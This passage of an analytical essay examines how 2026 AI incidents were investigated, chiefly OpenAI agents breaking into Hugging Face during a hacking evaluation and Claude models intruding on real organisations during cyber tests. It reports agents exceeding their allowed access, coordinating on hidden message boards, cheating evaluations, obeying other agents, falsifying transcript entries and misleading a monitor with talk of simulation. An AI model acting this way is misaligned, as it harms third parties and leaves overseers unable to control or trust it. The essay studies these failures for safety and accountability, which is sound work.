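METR had no similar chance to comment on OpenAI's report, which drew on METR's findings. METR did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check it. METR's own report did not confirm OpenAI's account, but the two came out on the same day, and a reader could easily have taken METR's report as confirmation.

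### The next invitation

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, including OpenAI. During the inquiry, it was aware that it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

Few investigators would admit this, and METR's readers are better off knowing it. The motive was not purely selfish, because the public will know less about the next incident if laboratories stop inviting outsiders. But this makes the pressure harder to resist, since toning down a criticism can seem responsible.

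OpenAI invited METR back, so the August report evidently did not end METR's access. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI may tolerate harsh criticism, or the August report may not have been harsh enough to show whether it does.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

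Critics of these terms argue that such an inquiry would not be considered independent in any other industry. They object that a very small team had to work from an agreed list of questions, and that the list left out some of the most alarming events, including the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems. In their view, OpenAI got good publicity for accepting outside scrutiny without receiving much of it. Some praise the researchers and criticize only the company. They want the law to require laboratories, after sufficiently severe incidents, to accept independent investigators with the kind of access the NTSB has.

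METR published its defence in the report, before these criticisms were made. It points out that OpenAI gave outsiders access during its own investigation, answered their questions at a busy time and shared far more data when they asked for it. METR believes this sets "an excellent precedent" for investigating other incidents.

METR's review is good evidence of what the agents did. METR measured how complete its data was instead of relying on OpenAI's word, and it published findings that were probably unwelcome to the company, such as that it found no agent that had tried to alert a human. But the critics are right that the review was not an independent investigation of OpenAI. It provides no evidence on whether the company's staff and managers acted reasonably, so citing it on that question would be a mistake.

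The voluntary arrangement was also fast. METR published four weeks after agreeing the terms, whereas the NTSB took a year to investigate the Washington collision. Legislators would first have to pass a law to create an AI investigator with the NTSB's powers.

METR's argument about precedent is less convincing. OpenAI set a precedent for the terms as well as the access, so the next laboratory can present a right to redact and a list of agreed questions as normal practice.

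### Anthropic's wider terms

A few weeks later, Anthropic offered METR better terms to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Under the agreement, which Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents took place, so it can look for a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but METR cannot enforce this because both organisations must agree to any extension.

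The outside inquiry was useful even before it began. In July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set that their search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It might have discovered the missing set anyway, but its first search had been internal and hurried, and nobody outside could have noticed the gap.

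METR had apparently not published its report on these incidents by late November. The report was not on METR's list of updates as of 23 November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the August report on OpenAI. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement in early September, they had already ended. METR did publish a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

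### What redaction removes

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how redaction can affect an outside inquiry, although it is not about an incident. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave them internal data that no outsider had seen, but it could redact anything that was not public. The researchers explain that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative for reaching those conclusions.

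METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's models from improving further. This finding is important because bottlenecks are a main reason to expect progress to slow down. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, which thezvi complained about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore cannot see which bottlenecks METR considered or why it dismissed them.

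This matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read it differently. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. That passage also appears in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report's opening.

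Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons for them: the details are commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second reason is serious because it concerns public safety as well as Anthropic's profits. But both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have published if safety were its only concern.

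The redactions did not prevent METR from criticising Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same redaction right, argues that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds by July. KSL also quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. A redaction right can therefore leave a reviewer's conclusions intact while removing the information readers need to check them.

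In both November reports, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This right should be the minimum for any incident report. Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) went further when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the full text and judged the redactions by four criteria: their general nature and extent, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they were material.

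Someone with access to the full text could apply the same criteria to an incident report. The balance would probably vary considerably within a single report. Hugging Face needs to know in detail what an agent did on its servers, and that information is hardly a trade secret. How OpenAI trained the agent is a trade secret, but the training may also have helped cause the incident.

### Who checks the investigators

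An investigator who is independent of the laboratory should still be accountable to someone else, which Bovens calls a forum. The checks on the NTSB include its members' published dissents, its public docket and an outside review by RAND. METR has fewer such checks, though its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the Hugging Face incident to the US Senate in September.

**The right of reply.** The people under investigation are often the first to notice an investigator's mistakes. When METR could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack, OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. This correction was useful, but OpenAI commented privately, on drafts it could also redact. A laboratory could instead point out factual errors before publication and publish its disagreements separately, as the parties to an NTSB investigation can, so that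 readers can compare the two accounts.

Other people can correct errors after publication only if they have the evidence. The researchers analysed OpenAI's transcripts on the company's premises, and another team would need its own invitation to repeat the work. Anthropic has done better in one case by publishing the transcript of the incident it considers the most worrying of its four. In that incident, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anyone can now check Anthropic's reading of the transcript, and will be able to check METR's.

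Anthropic's experience is one example of why this is worth doing. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by its models. By September it had withdrawn that judgement because it decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Some of the organisations best qualified to investigate AI incidents have had incidents of their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported one on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

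Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by one outside partner. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page names the partner in the Mythos 5 case as Irregular. The environment was misconfigured, which left it open to the internet. Anthropic had valued such partners partly because they provide "independent, third-party assessments" of its models. A partner may well be independent enough to assess a model, but after an incident in a test it built, investigators also have to examine the partner's work.

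METR, which also tests AI agents, reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update (METR, 2026). This is reassuring but not conclusive, given that Anthropic's first scan missed an incident. In the same post, METR disclosed two attempts by outsiders to get into its own systems, a concern for every laboratory that shares confidential data with it. In March, attackers stole a key for using publicly available AI models, and others later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR, which had security consultants help with the investigation, believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information.

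METR had also evaluated one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. It published that evaluation on 26 June, less than two weeks before OpenAI resumed the test. An investigator in that position may be reluctant to find that their own evaluation missed something. Nothing suggests that this affected METR's findings, and its familiarity with the model may have helped.

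So few people can do this work that banning anyone with ties to a laboratory would leave hardly any investigators. It would be more practical to require investigators to disclose all their ties and to bar them from leading an inquiry into any system they helped to build, test or approve. Under this rule, METR could still have studied the research model behind most of the attack, but someone else would have had to judge whether the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol should have given a warning.

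## Finding causes when the actor is an AI system

An investigator with full access and no ties to the laboratory still has to decide what counts as a cause. Accident investigators have several methods for this, but they developed them for machines and the people who run them. An AI agent fits neither category well, because it makes choices as a pilot does, but investigators can copy it and run it again.

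### The but-for test

The simplest way to test whether something caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face without internet access, so that access was a cause of the break-in.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither counts as a cause under the test, because the house would have burned anyway. The message board on which the agents planned the attack raises a similar problem. One agent set it up on 8 July, but METR found that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Without the later board, the agents would probably have used the earlier one. So under the test, the board where hundreds of agents coordinated the attack was not a cause of it.

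OpenAI's repairs had the same problem. In early July the company closed a flaw that had let agents take control of a shared server, and within days the agents found other flaws in it. Neither the first flaw nor the later ones were strictly necessary for the incident. All of them were in a server that every agent could use and that could reach the internet.

The test also accepts too many causes, because every event depends on a long chain of conditions. The agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove success in the evaluation. They didn't submit them because they had read the paper describing the evaluation and expected a check on how they had obtained the codes. According to METR, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the codes would have earned full marks. Without this mistaken belief, the agents would probably have cheated by submitting the codes and left Hugging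 Face alone. The belief therefore counts as a cause, but correcting it would only have left OpenAI with false scores and the same unsafe server.

### Five whys

Toyota made this method famous in its factories. The investigator asks why an event happened, then asks why about the answer, and carries on for about five rounds until she reaches something the organisation can change. For the Hugging Face break-in, she might write:

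1. Why did the agents break in? They wanted to know how OpenAI would score their test.
2. Why did they want to know that? They hoped to cheat without the scorer noticing.
3. Why did they cheat? Many of them had tasks that they could not complete in the intended way.
4. Why did they have such tasks? The test's developers could not always tell whether a task had a solution.
5. Why did the agents keep trying? OpenAI had given them no safe way to give up.

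This chain leads to better tasks. Another investigator might first ask why the agents *could* break in, and her chain would lead to the shared server. Both chains are accurate, but neither reaches the staff who advised on 27 June that nobody needed to stop the test. The method works well for a small outage with one main cause, but in a larger incident the first answer largely determines the investigator's conclusion.

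### Layers of defence

James Reason, whose test of culpability appeared earlier, also produced the best-known model of how accidents happen. An organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes can be *active failures*, which are mistakes by people doing the work, or *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses that designers or managers created earlier.

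The investigator lists the safeguards that should have stopped the event and works out how each one failed and why. This keeps her from stopping at the first failure and shows where an organisation had too few safeguards. After its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment.

The picture of layers with holes is less suitable when the hazard can search for the holes. Unlike a fire, OpenAI's agents tried many routes and told one another which ones worked. One weakness can also create another if the layers share a component. OpenAI's shared server supplied software, carried the agents' messages and gave them internet access. OpenAI now says that security controls must be independent of one another.

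### CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. At every level of an organisation, people or machines set limits on what the level below may do, and they need feedback to know whether those limits are working. An accident means that some limit, which she calls a *constraint*, was missing or that nobody enforced it. Her method is called CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, and has five steps:

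1. Define the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraints that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what controls each part, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each controller, establish what it should have done, what it did, what it knew and why its actions made sense at the time.
4. Look for problems that cross levels, such as poor communication or conflicting goals.
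5. Recommend changes and check later whether they work.

The third step resembles Allspaw's search for a second story, but Leveson applies it to executives and regulators as well as engineers. This makes CAST the best of the three methods when a management decision may have contributed to an incident. It is also the most demanding, because the investigator needs evidence from every level.

CAST needs supplementing at the lowest level, where the controller is an AI agent. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan divide the possible causes into three groups. System factors include the agent's training data. Contextual factors include its instructions and any hostile text planted for it to read. Cognitive factors are errors such as misunderstanding a request. Ezell et al. want investigators to have the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access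 to it, and information about the agent's tools, so that they can tell these causes apart.

In the Hugging Face case, the impossible tasks were a contextual factor and the mistaken belief about scoring was a cognitive one. The groups overlap, since training may cause an agent to misread its situation. The framework also focuses on the agent, so it works better as part of a CAST analysis than as a replacement for one.

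### The Hugging Face incident, level by level

The loss was unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems and its customers' data. The constraint that should have prevented it is that an agent under test must not affect anyone outside the test.

At the level of the task, each agent needed either a problem it could solve or an acceptable way to stop. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test involved. These tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. The agents' instructions did tell them to use one specified weakness in the target, and METR found that they often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task.

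The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most were apparently interested in both. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. What the agents were looking for affects which fix would work, because hiding solutions would not deter an agent looking for the scorer.

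At the infrastructure level, OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline. But they needed software packages, which OpenAI supplied through the shared server, and many of them used the same login. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. A CAST investigator would ask who was responsible for updating that understanding. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the server since 12 May, and had used it to reach the internet by 26 May.

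Monitoring and response had a different problem, which was that information apparently did not reach the people who needed it. An internal team noticed a message board and forbidden internet access in late May. The responders who looked into the alert of 27 June also found agents using the server as a message board. What these two groups knew could have changed the decision to resume testing. Yet the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. They closed the known flaw and rebuilt the server, which erased the board only as a side effect. Neither report explains why the leaders did not have this information, and that may be the most important unanswered question about the incident.

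In training, the constraint is that a model should not be rewarded for getting around restrictions. OpenAI re-examined a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. It found that complex cheating became more common during the run and that training reinforced it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI believes this communication grew out of training in which it had deliberately let agents work together.

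The evidence that training was a cause is suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI says the reinforcement "may have contributed", and a rising trend does not show what would have happened without the reinforcement. The explanation is more plausible because OpenAI trained the research model while the first message board and the accidental internet access were available, so a fault in the infrastructure may have helped to create the fault in the model. A list of separate layers could easily miss this connection. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of *alignment*, the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions, as of security.

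Management is the level with the least published analysis. Someone approved a test with reduced safeguards and tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days, two days after OpenAI had discovered a serious compromise. OpenAI writes that its technical report concentrates on technical lessons and that it is still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. A CAST analysis would also extend above the company to regulators, whose rules neither report examines.

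| Level | Constraint or feedback that was missing | OpenAI's account | METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A solvable problem or an acceptable way to stop | Reached | Reached |
| Shared infrastructure | Separation of agents from one another and from the internet | Reached in detail | Described, but safeguards outside the scope |
| Monitoring and response | A way for news of the message boards to reach those who could stop tests | Partly reached: what happened, but not why | Outside the scope |
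| Training | No reward for getting around restrictions | Partly reached: trends and a likely explanation | Outside the scope |
| Management | A review of the known dangers before testing resumed | Left to a separate review | Outside the scope |

METR left two questions unresolved because, it says, they were out of scope. The first was why the agents took orders from other agents. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain it, but METR did not investigate this. The second was whether the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off would have prevented the attack, although METR thinks they would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

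The dates had a similar effect. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the review as covering only 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but Fortune's description is nearly right in practice, because METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the server. Although OpenAI had all the evidence and set its own scope, its published analysis did not cover management.

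### Anthropic's three accounts

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic then published three accounts in six weeks, each with a different diagnosis of its incidents.

The first was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which appeared on 30 July, a week after the company began looking. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of them, across three incidents. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness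 is the software that runs a model in a test.

In the same post, Anthropic invoked "a blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the repairs as if it were entirely responsible. This was fair to its partner, and Anthropic also extended something like a presumption of good faith to its models. Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that Claude believed this.

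On 31 August, Anthropic still counted the operational failure as a cause but added two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, which it defined as interpreting evidence so as to keep a first conclusion. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic also suspected that flawed training tasks, which a model could complete only by cheating, had contributed.

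The third account, on 9 September, gave evidence for both faults and renamed the first *biased reasoning*. By then Anthropic had completed its wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan had picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Including the January incident, the total was seven runs in four incidents.

In Ezell and his colleagues' terms, Anthropic began with a contextual cause and later added cognitive and possibly system ones. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if its partner's environment had been properly isolated, which makes the configuration error a but-for cause but does not exclude others. The model would also have prevented harm if it had stopped at the first clear sign of a real company. In July, Anthropic mistakenly treated the two explanations as alternatives and chose between them too early.

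### Re-running the model

If the laboratory has kept the model and the transcript, investigators of an AI incident can return the model almost exactly to an earlier moment, with no memory of what happened next. They give it the transcript up to a chosen point, change one thing and let it continue, as many times as they like. Investigators of an air crash can put other pilots in a simulator, but they cannot do this with the original pilot.

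In an invented example, an agent under test attacks and damages another company's database, and investigators suspect that it did so partly because its instructions did not allow it to give up. They rerun the agent from the moment before the attack 200 times with the original instructions and 200 times with permission to stop. It attacks in 60 of the runs with the original instructions (30%) and in 30 of the runs with permission to stop (15%).

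The difference is 15 percentage points, but it would vary somewhat if the investigators repeated the experiment. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points

The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is roughly 7 to 23 points, so permission to stop very probably lowers the risk. With only 20 runs of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would be about −10 to 40 points, and the investigators could not tell whether permission helped or made things worse.

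The result also makes the but-for test a question of degree. If permission to stop never provokes an attack, about half of the attacks in the first set would not have happened if the agent had been given that permission, though the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. These ranges account only for chance, not for the possibility that the agent behaves differently in a re-run than it did in the real incident.

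Anthropic ran many experiments of this kind on the three incidents it had found first. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real, just before it chose its plan | It noted that the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but took the out-of-bounds step about 45% of the time either way |
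| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model | The real company's name replaced with a fictional one | It stopped in 0% of runs instead of 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | It gave up every time within four turns of finding its target offline |
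| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It went on interacting with the target in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target forbidding access | It went on in 23% of runs, mostly only reading data |

The three models evidently went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission, but not to further evidence that its target was real, which it already accepted. Mythos 5 recognized evidence that the system might be real but continued anyway. It abandoned its original plan only when the transcript explicitly stated that it had reached the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. The reminders suggest a practical limit on written instructions. The incident runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a rule given at the start may have lost much of its effect long before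 the end.

The 5.5% in the table led Anthropic to revise an earlier conclusion. In July, the company had pointed out that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped by itself once it recognised a real company, and took this as a cautious reason for optimism. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each further block of ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is nearer the truth, and now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. A conventional investigation could not have found this out, because it would have had only the one event to study.

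These experiments have weaknesses. Each starts with a history that may already contain bad behaviour, and the model may simply be continuing it. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model invented the responses of the outside systems. AI models also graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, which seems right.

Anthropic also built new simulations in which a model started from the beginning. In an unsolvable hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. But because the exercise was simulated, any model that wrote that its surroundings were fake was correct. The simulation therefore cannot show how often a model would do harm in a real system that it mistook for a fake one.

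In another simulation, Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the production models it tested carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of roughly 26% to 52%. This gives some outside support to OpenAI's explanation about training. It is weaker evidence than a test on the model that led the attack, but METR could not run that test because OpenAI had locked the model away.

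### What Anthropic could learn by investigating itself

The strongest argument for letting a laboratory investigate itself is that it may know where to look for causes. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model was rewarded only for accepting that it had failed. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training because it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

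Anthropic now calls the removal of those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour. To check, it trained another version with more tasks of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where a lower score is better, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. An outside investigator would have needed luck or an employee's help to learn that Anthropic had chosen between two versions. In CAST's terms, Anthropic traced the cause from the model's behaviour through its training to a human decision. It also published this unflattering account voluntarily.

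However, the history of the diagnosis counts against self-investigation. Anthropic's first account was the most favourable to the company, and it stood for a month. In it, Anthropic compared Claude with OpenAI's models, which, unlike Claude, had exploited a new vulnerability to escape. Haste alone does not explain why the error favoured the company, although Anthropic says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and a week is a short time. Anthropic was also preparing transcripts for METR when it found the gap in its first search, so it did not improve its account entirely on its own.

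Anthropic has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. In its three posts, it says little about how the misunderstanding with its partner arose, which an ordinary blameless review would try to establish. It attributes the choice of the second version to "imperfect information", but no outsider has published a judgement on whether the information was that poor.

Anthropic's experience suggests that investigators should use a laboratory's own experiments but treat its early conclusions as provisional. The experiments can be very informative, and outsiders can repeat at least some of them if they have the model and the transcript. Self-interest is much more likely to influence a laboratory's decision to call an incident operational rather than a failure of alignment, so someone else should make that decision or at least review it.

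### Testimony and transcripts

Investigators of AI incidents still need engineers and managers to speak candidly, because an agent's transcript can't show why those people made their decisions. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers may have been overworked, or their criteria may have been unclear. They are the best people to ask, and they will probably answer more openly if they do not expect punishment. The same applies to OpenAI's on-call staff and to the managers who resumed the test.

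Unlike a person, a model has no job or licence to lose, and investigators have no good reason to think that promising not to punish it would make its account more truthful. They have to test its transcript against other evidence. Anthropic showed each result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

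Questioning the model did not settle the matter. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. The wording changed the answers, much as a human witness may speak more freely in confidence. Anthropic cannot tell from the numbers which answers were closer to the truth. It also searched the model's internal activity for unstated doubt, and found a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called it simulated. The tool that reads these signals can report things that are not there, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

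Written reasoning can also mislead the systems that read it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it wrongly treated the activity as allowed after reading the model's talk of a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. METR had a similar difficulty when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts, because the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Recorded actions need checking too, since METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although only in small and obvious tests.

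Scepticism about the model should not turn into blaming it. Investigators could conclude that Mythos 5 was reckless, retire it and stop there, much as a manager might dismiss an engineer and close the case. This is Dekker's "Bad Apple Theory" applied to software, and it is more tempting than blaming a person because a model cannot object. The next model may then be trained on the same tasks and run in the same badly isolated environment.

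Promising a model that it won't be penalized can still help prevent incidents. When Anthropic told its research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always gave up soon after its target disappeared. A similar promise to an engineer helps investigators learn what she did. Anthropic learned nothing from its promise about the model's motives in the original run, but it may have found a way to prevent another incident.

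## What is owed to the people outside

Investigators can find every cause of an incident without doing anything for the people it harmed, who may not know it happened. Blameless review offers these people particularly little, because it is based on a bargain between a company and its own staff.

### The bargain argument

In a blameless review, an engineer trades candour for her employer's promise not to punish her honest mistakes. The case against expecting an outsider to accept the same terms has four premises:

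1. She never joined the bargain.
2. She bears the cost of the incident.
3. She gains little from what the laboratory learns.
4. She cannot see whether the laboratory made the repair.

If these are true, the laboratory cannot expect her to give up blame, or treat its own review as settling what it owes her.

People outside a laboratory never agreed to its blameless reviews, but airline passengers never agreed to Annex 13 either. Governments agreed to it for them and left them free to sue. A laboratory has no authority to agree on outsiders' behalf, but it doesn't need any if it promises only to protect its employees' jobs. The lack of consent matters when a company offers its review as a substitute for answering to the people it harmed.

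The second premise fits the Hugging Face break-in well. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Commercial AI models refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its own products or its customers' data. It has since spent more than US$500,000 a day looking for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, but this money pays for computing and doesn't reimburse anyone.

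The third premise is the weakest. Hugging Face has good reason to want OpenAI to learn, since OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face customers' exposed login tokens on 13 and 26 May, during other work. OpenAI's disclosure in July also led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found break-ins the victims had not noticed. However, outsiders gained from the lesson only because OpenAI published it, and they do not gain equally. A small firm that an agent comes across once may never encounter that laboratory's agents again, and it bears its whole loss while sharing the benefit with everyone else on the internet.

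The fourth premise is largely true. Hugging Face can check that it has closed the holes in its own servers, but it cannot inspect OpenAI's test environment. An external auditor could inspect it and tell the victims what she found.

### Prevention and the fear of lawsuits

Defenders of blameless review can reply that outsiders gain most from prevention. Hugging Face's loss is in the past, and the next victim could be a hospital. If companies expect lawyers to use every admission against them, they will record and publish less, and the same failures will happen again.

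Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Such a report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew.

There is much better evidence that fear suppresses information from individuals than from companies. The air traffic controllers in Denmark and at Schiphol feared that they or their colleagues would be punished or prosecuted. A company has lawyers to protect it, and customers and governments who may punish silence. In the week after a safety group sued OpenAI over the break-in, a senior OpenAI executive still apologised publicly for the company's conduct in another incident. And if California is right that OpenAI admitted far more incidents to state investigators than to the public,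 legal pressure produced information that voluntary disclosure had not.

The reply is a good reason to protect what witnesses tell investigators, but it doesn't justify delaying telling a company that an agent has been inside its servers, or making that company pay for the damage. A laboratory can compensate the company without blaming any of its own engineers.

### Four claims

An outsider may have four claims on a laboratory. *Notice* means telling her promptly that an incident has happened and what it affected. *Explanation* means telling her how and why it happened. *Voice* means letting her ask questions, supply evidence and comment before the findings are final. *Remedy* may mean compensation, help with repairs or a change in the laboratory's conduct.

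| Claim | Blameless review | External audit | No-blame investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | May discover the incident, but the laboratory decides when to tell anyone | Can check whether the laboratory has a notification procedure and follows it | Can keep those affected informed during the inquiry |
| Explanation | Detailed, if the laboratory publishes it | Limited mostly to whether the laboratory met the criteria | Published causes, based on evidence from several organisations |
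| Voice | By invitation | Little, unless the auditor chooses to interview outsiders | Through parties, appointed experts or a public docket |
| Remedy | Repairs to the laboratory's own systems | Can confirm that the repairs took place | Recommendations only |

Independent investigation is the best of the three methods for giving outsiders an explanation and a voice. Outsiders depend mainly on the laboratory's internal review for notice, because its staff are often the only people who know about the incident. None of the three methods provides compensation, so an outsider who wants it needs a settlement, an insurer or a court.

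### How long outsiders waited for notice

People affected by an incident wait first for the laboratory to discover what its model did, and then for it to tell them. Four cases from 2026 show how much this wait can vary.

| Outsider | Event | Laboratory made the connection | Laboratory gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Three organisations that Claude models broke into | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
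| Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was one of the victims. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI could hardly have given notice faster once it knew. After OpenAI's public announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind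 breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The organisations that Claude broke into needed to be told, because a company that does not know its credentials have leaked has no reason to change them. Anthropic found the three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations on the Monday. It initially reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. In the most serious case, Claude had taken credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

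### The Medicare portal

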